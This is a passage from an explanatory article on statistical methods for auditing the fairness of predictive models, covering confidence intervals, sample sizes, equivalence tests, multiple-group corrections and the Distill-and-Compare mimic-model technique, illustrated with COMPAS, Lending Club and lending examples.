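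Only people who repaid count towards a false positive rate, so the precision depends mainly on the group with fewer of them. If the auditor had data on 800 people who repaid in Group A but only 60 in Group B, the interval would extend 12.1 points either side of the gap. Adding another 7,200 people who repaid in Group A would reduce that only to 11.9 points.

The uncertainty in a false negative rate depends on the number of defaulters. Group A has only 200, so it contributes most of the uncertainty even though the groups are the same size. The gap of 15 points has an interval from 7 to 23 points. With a tenth of the borrowers, the interval would run from −10 to 40 points, and the auditor could not tell which group had the higher rate.

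For measures without a simple formula, auditors often use the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the audit set, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) applies the method to an early warning system whose test data included 42 people of unknown gender. The system caught 67% of the true cases among them, but the interval runs from 44% to 88%.

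*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. If a model flagged none of ten reliable borrowers, every sample redrawn from those ten would also contain no flags, and the interval for the false positive rate would run from 0% to 0%. Yet a model with a false positive rate of 25% would flag none of ten reliable borrowers about 6% of the time.

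Several records from one person also give less information than the same number of records from different people. In a hospital dataset used in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison between racial groups uses 43 and 31 readmissions, which came from only 38 and 24 patients. An auditor with such data should resample patients instead of hospital visits.

These intervals cover only sampling error, the effect of chance on who is in the sample. Collecting more data would not correct faulty labels or reveal the outcomes of refused applicants. If the auditor has calculated bounds for those problems, sampling error widens them at both ends.

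### How many people an audit needs

An auditor who has to pay for data can estimate in advance how much to collect. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give this formula for the total number of people:

*n* = [ (1.96 + 0.84) × (*σ*<sub>1</sub> + *σ*<sub>2</sub>) / (expected gap − tolerated gap) ]²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the expected gap. Each *σ* describes how much the measure varies in one group. For a selection rate *r*, *σ*² is *r*(1 − *r*). For a false positive rate, *σ*² is FPR × (1 − FPR) divided by the share of the group without the outcome, because only those members count toward that rate.

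The tutorial's example is a model that predicts which Americans earn more than $50,000. It gave a positive prediction for 35% of Black people and 44% of white people, a gap of 9.3 points. The two values of *σ* are 0.476 and 0.496. With a tolerated gap of zero, the auditor needs:

(2.8 × 0.972/0.093)² ≈ 855 people

The model also correctly identified 68% of Black high earners and 79% of white high earners. This gap is larger, but detecting it would take 1,379 people because only high earners count towards it. Detecting a 3-point gap in false positive rates would take 6,540 people.

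These figures assume that the auditor can choose how many people to sample from each group. The best split is in proportion to each group's *σ*, which here is roughly half from each. Only 7% of the people in the dataset were Black, and if the sample had the same makeup, the auditor would need about 3,200 people instead of 855.

By the same formula, about 130 borrowers would be enough to detect the lender's 23-point gap. But if the false positive rates were 10% and 15%, the auditor would need about 2,000. Detecting a gap half that size would take roughly four times as many. The auditor has to guess the rates before collecting the data. Singh and colleagues suggest taking them from an earlier audit, the model's training data or a small pilot study, and treating the resulting sample size as a rough approximation.

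### Showing that a gap is small

The lender's model had a positive predictive value of 60% in both groups. But it flagged only 200 people in Group A and 500 in Group B, so the interval for the difference runs from −8 to 8 percentage points. The auditor found no gap, but a gap of 7 points could still exist.

To show that any gap is small, the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable. If the tolerance is 5 points, the model passes when the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, and fails when the whole interval lies outside that range. Any other result is inconclusive. The lender's model fails on false positives and is inconclusive on positive predictive value. Passing on positive predictive value would take more than 5,000 borrowers, even if the measured difference were zero.

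This approach is called equivalence testing and comes from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two products have the same effect. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend it for audits of insurance prices, with verdicts of Pass, Fail or Insufficient Information. The test puts the burden of proof on the company. If regulators treated an inconclusive result as a pass, a company would benefit from collecting less data about minorities.

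Anterior, a company that automates the approval of medical treatment for US health insurers, used a 5-point tolerance to audit its own product. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compares the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the interval for the difference, −1.7 to 0.7 points, was within the tolerance. The results for age and socioeconomic status were also within it.

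Race was known in only 920 cases. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and the interval for the difference ran from −4.8 to 3.7 points. That is just inside the 5-point tolerance, but after the researchers adjusted for treatment type and other patient characteristics, the intervals extended beyond 5 points in at least one direction. They called the result inconclusive, which seems right. The tolerance is also wide for a system that is wrong about 6% of the time, since one group's error rate could be nearly twice another's and still be within it.

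An auditor who wants to prove a violation needs different evidence from one who wants an early warning. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop separate tests for the two purposes. The test for proving a violation limits the chance of reporting one when the model's gap is within the tolerance. The tests for early warnings produce more false alarms when the gap is near the tolerance, but they miss fewer real violations.

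When an interval includes the tolerance, even small technical changes can reverse a verdict. *Same Model, Different People* compares the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Among pass-or-fail verdicts based only on the measured gap, 6 of the 17 whose interval included the 5-point tolerance changed, but none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. Equivalence tests were less stable, and one model stopped passing even though its original interval, 3.2 to 4.6 points, was entirely within the tolerance.

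Even when auditors use 95% intervals, more than 5% of the conclusions they draw can be wrong. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) points out that the error rate among conclusive audits is the share of all audits that reach a wrong conclusion divided by the share that reach any conclusion. If 5% of all audits reach a wrong conclusion and only 20% reach any conclusion, a quarter of the conclusions are wrong.

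### Comparing many groups

An auditor who tests enough groups will find differences by chance. If a model treats 20 separate groups equally and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

Summarising the differences in one number doesn't solve the problem. Common summaries include the gap between the best and worst groups and the variance of the groups' rates. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that such summaries tend to be too high because they count random variation as disparity. For the variance, they prove that:

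average observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people and a model that is 80% accurate for everyone. The true variance in accuracy between groups is zero, but the sampling variance of each group's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032. The observed accuracies would therefore have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, and the best and worst groups would typically be more than 25 points apart.

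To correct for this, the auditor subtracts the average sampling variance. For a group with observed rate *Y* and size *n*, the auditor estimates the rate's sampling variance as *Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n*. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the auditor reports zero.

That works for a single estimate, but the bootstrap needs a second correction. Each new sample starts from observed rates that already contain random error, and resampling adds more. For each bootstrap sample, the auditor should therefore subtract the average of:

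2*Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n* − *Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n*²

Here *Y* is the rate in the bootstrap sample. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each situation and checked how often the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
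| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also tested a model that predicts income from 1994 US census data. Without correction, the intervals indicated that the share of high earners the model identified differed by race and by age. With both corrections, the intervals included zero. The model may still treat some of these groups differently, but the data were too sparse to show it. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

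A summary also can't show which groups a model treats badly. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, provide a method for finding them, even when the groups overlap. They applied it to COMPAS scores for 6,781 people, with groups for every combination of race, sex and age, and looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average.

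For each group, the method uses the bootstrap to estimate the standard error, then calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true gap were exactly 5 points. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and applies a rule known as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With *m* groups, the auditor finds the largest *k* for which:

*k*th smallest p-value ≤ 0.10 × *k*/*m*

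The auditor then flags the *k* groups with the smallest p-values. With 50 groups, flagging one group would require a p-value of 0.002 or less, and flagging ten would require the tenth smallest p-value to be 0.02 or less. On average, no more than 10% of the flags should be false.

The proof covers large samples and yes-or-no measures such as false positives. It assumes that the auditor knows the average rate used for comparison. In practice the auditor usually has to estimate this rate, but in 1,000 trials on income data, the share of false flags stayed well below 10% even when the rate wasn't known.

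For COMPAS, the method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. It traced the high false positive rate among Black defendants mainly to young defendants. It also confirmed the low positive predictive value for women, particularly those under 25.

Cherian and Candès use a stricter guarantee for declaring that a model performs adequately for a group, because they consider a false assurance worse than a false alarm. An auditor can calculate bounds for every group that all hold at once with 95% probability. These bounds are wider than intervals calculated separately for each group, especially for small groups.

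No correction can make up for the lack of information in a small group. In simulations reported in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a clear result as unresolved. If the auditor has reason to suspect harm, they can collect more data, combine similar groups, or examine how the system makes its decisions.

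### Combining trusted and predicted labels

Sometimes an auditor has model outputs for thousands of people but can afford to check the outcomes of only a few hundred. Another model can predict the missing outcomes. A random sample of trusted labels can then correct the predictions' errors, just as relabelling a sample corrected the lender's faulty default records. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and its basic estimate of a rate is:

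average prediction for the unlabelled people + average of (true label − prediction) for the labelled people

Suppose a model predicts that 46% of 10,000 Group B borrowers defaulted. The auditor checks the outcomes of another 200 at random. Of these, 16 repaid although the model predicted default, and 4 defaulted although it predicted repayment. The correction is (4 − 16)/200, or −6 points, so the estimated default rate is 40%. The interval extends 4.4 points on either side, compared with 6.8 points if the auditor used only the 200 checked outcomes. The auditor would need about 470 checked outcomes to get the same precision without the model's predictions.

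The gain depends on how accurate the predictions are. If they were no better than coin tosses, the estimate would still be right on average, but the interval would extend almost 10 points on either side, so the auditor would do better to ignore the predictions.

Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, describe a related method called Infairness. For each group, the auditor uses the labelled cases to fit a model that estimates the probability of the outcome from the audited model's score and other available information, such as age. The auditor then applies it to the unlabelled cases. If *D* is 1 for a flagged person and 0 otherwise, and *m* is the person's estimated probability of the outcome, the false positive rate is:

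Σ*D*(1 − *m*) / Σ(1 − *m*)

In the simplest version, the only information is whether the audited model flagged someone. The auditor might use 200 checked borrowers from Group B to estimate that 60% of flagged and 20% of unflagged borrowers default. The auditor can then use the unlabelled borrowers to estimate much more precisely what share of the group the model flags.

The error rates are accurate in large samples even if the fitted model has the wrong form and its estimated probabilities are wrong for some people, as long as it includes the audited model's score and flag. Its errors then average out to roughly zero among both flagged and unflagged people in the labelled sample. The labelled people must also be a random sample, or at least a random sample within each group.

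Gao and Gronsbell tested Infairness on a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. They had trusted labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Compared with using only the labelled patients, Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%. That narrows the confidence intervals by about a quarter. Neither approach showed a significant racial gap.

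An older method relies on stronger assumptions about how scores relate to outcomes. In a simulation where these assumptions were false, its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000 labels, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Infairness's intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time in the same simulation, although they also became less reliable in a test with only 100 labels.

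### Choosing cases during the audit

Sometimes an auditor instead has trusted labels for every case but must pay for each query to the model. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method that uses earlier answers to choose the next queries. BAFA estimates the difference in AUC between two groups. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

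BAFA first queries a small sample from each group. It then trains two small language models to match the scores received so far, one while making the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two values. BAFA next queries the cases on which the two models disagree most, because those answers should narrow the range most, and repeats the process.

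The researchers tested the method on a hate speech classifier in which they had planted a gap of about 0.14, and on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model that they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They counted the queries needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below a set level. The comparison method chose cases at random within each group.

| Model | Target error | BAFA | Random within groups |
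|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The savings are large, but the results for GPT-4.1-mini are less useful than they look because its true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who guessed zero without making any queries would already be within 0.05. BAFA was also less accurate than random selection for the first 100 or so queries.

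A real auditor can't see the error, so has to rely on BAFA's range to decide when to stop. The range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate speech classifier but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which is very different from the small models that BAFA trains. Hartmann and colleagues therefore warn against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases. The repeated training also takes a lot of computing power, which may offset some of the savings.

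### Looking at the results before the audit ends

Ordinary tests assume that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. An auditor who recalculates the p-value after every case and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. An auditor who kept adding cases indefinitely would eventually find a "significant" failure in any model.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender's model wrongly flags more than 20% of reliable borrowers in any sizeable group. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and draws reliable borrowers one at a time. The money doubles when the model has flagged the borrower and falls by a quarter when it hasn't. If the false positive rate is exactly 20%, the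 expected result of each bet is:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

The auditor therefore can't expect to make money if the rate is 20% or lower. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks the total and whichever group each borrower comes from. Nine flags among 20 borrowers would bring the total to $21.60, which is enough to conclude that at least one group has a rate above 20%. At Group B's true rate of 33%, reaching $20 would take about 80 borrowers on average.

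Zhou and colleagues also developed versions that adjust the size of the bets during the audit. They tested these versions on a language model that extracted information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories and needed fewer cases to detect a failure than audits that sampled every category equally. In a separate simulation, an auditor who already knew where the failure was could detect it with 15 to 25 cases.

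A second series of bets can show that the model has passed, but only after the auditor has examined a preset minimum number of cases. A pass means that this search stopped finding groups below the required standard. In the simulation, auditors with weak search strategies often passed models with a planted failure.

Because the auditor seeks out difficult cases, they can't use the results to estimate an average error rate or the gap between two groups. The lender's auditor could use this method to find a group with an unacceptable false positive rate, but would need a separate random sample to measure the 23-point gap.

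## Comparing a transparent copy of the model with a model of the real outcomes

The lender's model wrongly flags 33% of the reliable borrowers in Group B and 10% of those in Group A. These rates don't show which part of the model causes the gap, however precisely the auditor measures them. The model might give too much weight to renting a home or having a short credit history. Or it might weigh everything correctly and flag more people in Group B because more of them have risky finances.

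Mistakes can also go unnoticed when the rates are equal. Suppose renting and having other debts are both more common in Group B, and the model overstates the risk from renting and understates the risk from other debts. The two mistakes could cancel out across the group, so that its average score matches its default rate. The lender would still refuse some renters without other debts who would have repaid.

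The auditor can look at smaller groups, but soon has too few people in each. Six characteristics with four possible values each give 4,096 combinations, about twice the number of borrowers in the example.

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to locate such mistakes without access to the model. The auditor needs only a table that lists each person's features (recorded characteristics such as age and income), the model's score and the real outcome. The auditor trains one readable model to predict the scores and another to predict the outcomes, then looks for features that the two treat differently. This method doesn't require the auditor to decide beforehand which features to suspect.

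### Distillation

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Researchers first used it to replace a large, slow "teacher" model with a smaller, faster "student". They trained the student on the teacher's answers to a set of examples, so they didn't need to know the correct answers. In an audit, the company's model is the teacher, and its answers are the scores in the table. For the student, the auditor chooses a type of model that people can read. Tan and colleagues call this student a mimic model.

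A mimic model describes the company's model but can't show whether that model is right. If the mimic gives renters a higher risk, renters may really default more often. The auditor therefore trains a second model of the same type, called the outcome model, on the real outcomes and compares the mimic with it.

Psychologists have compared human judgments with reality in a similar way since the 1950s. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) summarises their "lens model", which represents a judgment as a weighted sum of the cues the judge can see. Researchers check whether those weights match how well each cue predicts the outcome, and for human judges they often don't. Distill-and-Compare applies much the same idea to a model's scores, but uses a curve for each feature instead of a single weight.

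### Additive models

Both models in the comparison are additive, which means that they add up a separate contribution from each feature. The contributions come from curves called shape functions, as *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) explains. An age curve, for instance, gives the amount that each age adds to or subtracts from the prediction. Tan and colleagues also allow terms for pairs of features:

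*g*(prediction) = *h*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *h*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + Σ *h*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is a constant, *h*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the contribution of one feature, and *h*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>) is an extra contribution from two features together, such as being young and having a long criminal record. When the model predicts a score, *g* leaves the prediction unchanged. When it predicts a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, *g* converts the probability to log-odds:

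log-odds = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A borrower with a 20% chance of default has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds.

Apart from the pair terms, a feature's contribution in an additive model doesn't depend on the person's other features, so the auditor can subtract one model's age curve from the other's. Decision trees don't allow this, because one tree might consider age only for people with low incomes while the other has no such branch. Neural networks and random forests (large collections of trees) don't divide into matching parts either.

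Linear models are also additive, but they fit a straight line to each feature and can miss differences that flexible curves show. *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, an early version of the work by Tan, Caruana and colleagues, gives an example. With straight lines, COMPAS scores and rearrests did not differ in how they depended on age, but flexible curves showed a difference among the youngest defendants.

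### Putting scores and outcomes on one scale

To make the scores comparable with the outcomes, the auditor first works out what share of people with each score had the outcome and converts that share to log-odds. If the log-odds rise in a straight line with the score, as they did for COMPAS, the auditor can train the mimic model on the scores directly.

Risk scores don't always have a linear relationship with the log-odds of the outcome. The Chicago police gave people a score from 0 to 500 for their risk of being involved in a shooting. The share who were involved barely changed for scores below 350, then rose sharply. Tan and colleagues suggest that the developers may have stretched the part of the scale they cared about, or that the audited people differed from those in the training data. The researchers transformed the scores to make the relationship linear.

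Even when the relationship is linear, the units may differ. If each extra point on a ten-point scale goes with an increase of 0.25 in the log-odds, a contribution of 1.2 points to the score is equivalent to 0.3 log-odds. An auditor who wants to express differences as odds needs this conversion.

The transformation also removes errors that affect everyone equally. A model that doubled every borrower's odds of default would look correct afterwards, so the auditor should check the original scores for overall accuracy first. Differences between groups with the same score remain, because the transformation is the same for everyone.

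### Training the two models

The auditor trains the mimic model to minimise the average squared difference between its predictions and the company's scores. With *T* people in the table, where *S* is a person's score and *Ŝ* is the mimic model's prediction of it:

mimic loss = (1/*T*) × Σ (*S* − *Ŝ*)²

The outcome model uses the same people and features. Let *O* be 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and let *p* be the model's estimate of its probability. Training minimises:

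outcome loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ [ *O* × log *p* + (1 − *O*) × log(1 − *p*) ]

The published formula leaves out the minus sign, so training would have to maximise it as written. The loss is larger for confident mistakes. A borrower who repays adds 0.9 to the loss if the model predicted a 60% chance of default, and 2.3 if it predicted 90%.

Using the same people and features in both models rules out two causes of a false difference. But the company's model may use only some of the features in the table. The outcome model would then rely partly on the others, which can change its curves for the features the company does use. In the early version, Tan and colleagues recommend also training both models on only the company's features, if the auditor knows them.

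### Subtracting the curves

For each value of each feature, the auditor subtracts the outcome model's contribution from the mimic model's. Suppose that renting a home contributes 0.3 log-odds in the mimic model and 0.1 in the outcome model. The difference is 0.2, and since *e*<sup>0.2</sup> is 1.22, the lender's model gives renters odds of default about 22% higher than the outcomes justify. If the outcomes justify a 20% chance of default for a renter, the lender's model would estimate about 23%, and if they justify 40%, it would estimate about 45%.

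These figures compare renters with the average borrower, because each curve is centred on zero. They also assume the other features stay the same. If a renter is also young, the error for age might add to the error for renting or cancel it.

### How certain a difference is

Two models trained on a limited number of people will never match exactly, so the auditor needs a confidence interval for the difference. Tan and colleagues set aside 15% of the data for testing and split the rest into training and validation sets many times. They then repeat the whole process with other test sets. Both models use the same splits, and the variation in their curves gives the interval:

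difference ± 1.96 × √( variance of mimic + variance of outcome model − 2 × covariance )

The covariance measures how much the two estimates move together from split to split. When they tend to rise and fall together, their difference varies less.

The difference between the two models can be statistically significant even when their separate intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is not enough. Suppose the standard errors in the renting example were 0.05 for the mimic model and 0.08 for the outcome model, with no covariance. The separate intervals would overlap, running from 0.20 to 0.40 and from −0.06 to 0.26, but the interval for the difference would run from about 0.02 to 0.38, which excludes zero. The excess in the odds would then be between 2% and 47%.

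Each interval applies to one value of one feature, such as age 50. An age curve contains dozens of values, so some intervals will exclude zero by chance, as happens whenever an auditor compares many groups.

Tan and colleagues' intervals may be too narrow, although they call their variance estimate conservative, meaning that the intervals are more likely to be too wide. Their formula measures how much the results vary between splits that each leave out only 15% of the same data. For a simple average, results from such splits vary about 42% as much as results from new samples, and the formula doesn't scale up the variation to correct for this.

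Later work on the same kind of additive model suggests that these intervals are hard to get right. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, used artificial data with known true values. Ordinary bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 29% to 51% of the time. A new method came close to 95%, with intervals roughly five to seven times as wide. It applies to continuous quantities such as scores, but Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes and comparisons between models for future work, so it can't yet supply the interval that Distill-and-Compare needs.

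Confidence intervals do not correct for differences in how the two models learn. Training may flatten the outcome model's curves more than the mimic model's, because scores are precise numbers, while outcomes are yes or no and partly due to chance. An auditor can check this by drawing artificial outcomes from the mimic model's probabilities and training a new outcome model on them. If the new model's curves differ from the mimic model's, training caused the difference.

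### Why the table should include race and sex

The auditor gives both models protected attributes such as race and sex, even if the company's model doesn't use them. A model without race as an input can still be biased. Tan and colleagues argue that leaving race out only makes the bias harder to find, because it spreads the bias across related features such as income and education. If the mimic model has race as an input, its race curve can show score differences that the other features don't explain.

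They interpret a flat race curve as a sign that the company's model neither uses race nor produces racially biased scores. The second conclusion does not follow, because if the lender's model penalises certain neighbourhoods and the table includes neighbourhood, the mimic model can reproduce the scores perfectly with a flat race curve. The bias would appear in the neighbourhood curve if the mimic model gives some areas a higher risk than the outcome model does. The auditor therefore has to examine every curve and check which groups each difference affects.

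The curves also depend on how the software builds them. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of additive model to predict rearrest from the COMPAS data. One kind, trained by always using the most informative feature next, showed almost no effect of race. Another, trained by using the features in turn, showed a much larger effect. Their overall errors differed by only 0.5%, so one could not tell from accuracy which was right.

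Chang and colleagues recommend the second kind for finding bias because it is less likely to hide the effect of race in other features. In Distill-and-Compare, both models must at least use the same method. Otherwise, a difference between their race curves could come from the software.

### Tests on scores with known workings

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a formula that estimates whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. The formula gives three points if a suspicious object was the main reason for the stop, one point for signs of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the person's clothing. They used the formula to score 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a mimic model on 40 features. The mimic recovered the correct point values and assigned zero to the other 37 features.

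This was an easy test, because the formula is additive and the table contained everything it used. But such a test can catch serious errors in an auditor's own code. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a bug, found during development, in which the program read the wrong value from an explanation tool and reversed the direction of every effect. The program is now checked on a model in which a feature is known to raise the prediction.

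The Chicago police score was a harder test because its formula was unknown. The police had released data with 16 features and said the score used only eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model all 16. It relied on the eight that the police said they used and gave almost no weight to the rest, which included race and sex.

The outcome model did give weight to the eight unused features, so they contained information about who would be involved in a shooting. Without the outcome model, an auditor could not have known whether the police had left out useful information or irrelevant details.

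### What the comparison found in COMPAS

For COMPAS, Tan and colleagues used ProPublica's data on about 6,000 defendants. The score's formula is secret, so nobody could check these results against it.

| Feature | How the mimic model compares with the outcome model |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | Similar through most of the range |
| Age | Similar from 20 to 70, but much lower risk at 18 and 19, and different above 70 |
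| Race | Higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants |
| Sex | Higher risk for women and lower risk for men |

The agreement on prior offences is some evidence that the mimic model reflects how COMPAS works. The result for sex fits ProPublica's finding that women rated high risk were rearrested less often than men with the same rating.

The age result is most surprising for the youngest defendants, who had the highest risk of rearrest in the outcome model but a low risk in the mimic model. The difference above age 70 is much less certain, because only 0.5% of the defendants, about 30 people, were that old. The early version of the work did not find enough evidence of a difference in that age group. It also reported that COMPAS overstated the risk for Native Americans, but Chang and colleagues counted only 11 Native Americans in the data.

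The race result is compatible with the evidence that COMPAS is roughly calibrated for Black and white defendants. Calibration compares everyone with the same score, while the two models try to separate the effect of race from those of age, sex and criminal record. For example, COMPAS could overstate the risk from Black defendants of a given age and record but understate the risk from teenagers. If a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants were teenagers, the two errors could cancel out.

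COMPAS does not take race as an input, so the difference must come from something related to race. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argues that ProPublica's data can't show what that is. COMPAS uses up to 137 items from a questionnaire, including how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage, and the data contain few of these items. If the missing answers are related to age or race, a mimic model will attribute some of their effect to those features.

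Rudin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by examining the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no criminal history and low-risk answers, so they should show what age contributes by itself. The estimated contribution was highest for the youngest defendants and fell most steeply up to age 33. The mimic model's low risk at 18 and 19 contradicts this estimate and may therefore be due to missing features.

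They then subtracted the age contribution and tried to predict the rest of the score. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506 points, and they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But a constant difference of about 0.24 points between two groups of equal size would reduce the error by the same amount. For defendants under 33, being four years younger has about the same effect on the score. A small gain in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a racial difference that matters to the people scored.

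### What the comparison found at Lending Club

Lending Club, an online lending company, published its risk ratings and the results of its loans. Tan and colleagues studied loans from 2007 to 2011, all of which had been repaid or gone into default. They looked at the combined effect of loan year and home ownership on risk.

In both models, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than for later loans. The extra contribution reached 0.2 log-odds (22% higher odds) in the outcome model but was much smaller in the mimic model, possibly because Lending Club was slow to update its ratings as conditions changed. An auditor comparing error rates for borrowers with and without mortgages would have missed this difference unless they also separated the rates by year.

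In the early version of the work, the mimic model's curves for income and loan purpose were also almost flat, although both helped to predict default. Loans to small businesses were the riskiest and loans for weddings the safest. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company ignored income because borrowers reported it themselves and could easily lie.

That may be true, but the table also included each loan's interest rate. Lenders usually set the rate according to the rating. If Lending Club did so, the mimic model could predict most of the rating from the interest rate, and income would look unused even if the company had relied on it. Before training either model, an auditor should remove any feature that the score helped to determine.

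### Possible explanations for a difference

A difference between the curves shows where to investigate, but several causes could produce it. Tan and colleagues list four, with examples from COMPAS:

- Some people may be rare in the data used to build the model, to audit it or both. Only 19% of the defendants were women and 3% were aged 18 to 20.
- The developers may have deliberately kept the model simple where outcomes are hard to predict. This could explain the results for people over 70.
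- The model may have a different form from the additive models. Among very young defendants, risk depended strongly on combinations of age with sex, the seriousness of the charge and time spent in jail. If COMPAS can't represent such combinations, it may compensate by giving all very young people a lower score.
- The model may use features that are missing from the table. Tan and colleagues' own test suggests that this is true of COMPAS.

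They also mention that past discrimination may have biased the outcomes, in which case the two models could match while both are wrong.

The auditor can investigate some of these causes with the data they have, for example by counting the people at each value of a feature or adding pair terms to both models. But they would have to ask the company whether its developers simplified the model on purpose.

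### Explainable boosting machines

Tan and colleagues built their curves from many small decision trees, each using only one feature or one pair of features. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes free software that Microsoft researchers later released for models of this kind under the name "explainable boosting machine". The program goes through the features in turn, and each new tree corrects a little of the remaining error.

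Tree-based curves can show sudden jumps, which is useful in an audit. Chang and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where hospitals often don't take a certain measurement of lung function from healthier patients. Someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The tree-based curve showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332, but a smooth curve couldn't represent the drop and was distorted from 300 to 600. A lending rule that penalises everyone under 25 would produce a similar jump.

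Researchers still use these models in other fields. *SeqMaestro* (2026) applies them to genetic sequences. Below each curve, it plots the number of examples at each value, which helps readers avoid trusting a change based on very few cases. An auditor could do the same for defendants over 70.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) adds a training objective that rewards similar selection rates across groups. A lender might want this in its own model, but an auditor should not use it for a mimic model, because it could shrink the differences the audit is meant to detect.

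### Copies of neural networks and language models

The same researchers extended the mimic half of the method to neural networks in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018). Their additive curves describe a network's general behaviour, while most explanation tools at the time explained individual predictions.

Copying a text classifier can take many more examples than a small audit collects. When Hartmann and colleagues trained a language model to copy two such classifiers, the copy's gap between groups matched the original's only after about 500 to 750 queries. They decided not to use the copy in place of the classifier in their audit.

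*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses the psychologists' lens model to study how language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers could separate the two kinds of text using either the words or the language models' internal states. The models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, so the models had the information but used it badly. Laubrock could establish this only by inspecting the models' internal states, which most commercial systems don't allow.

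In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an AI wrote the transparent copies. The researchers trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 more versions, each with one deliberate flaw, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could query each model but not see inside it. It wrote formulas that closely reproduced the predictions, but they had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in at a glance.

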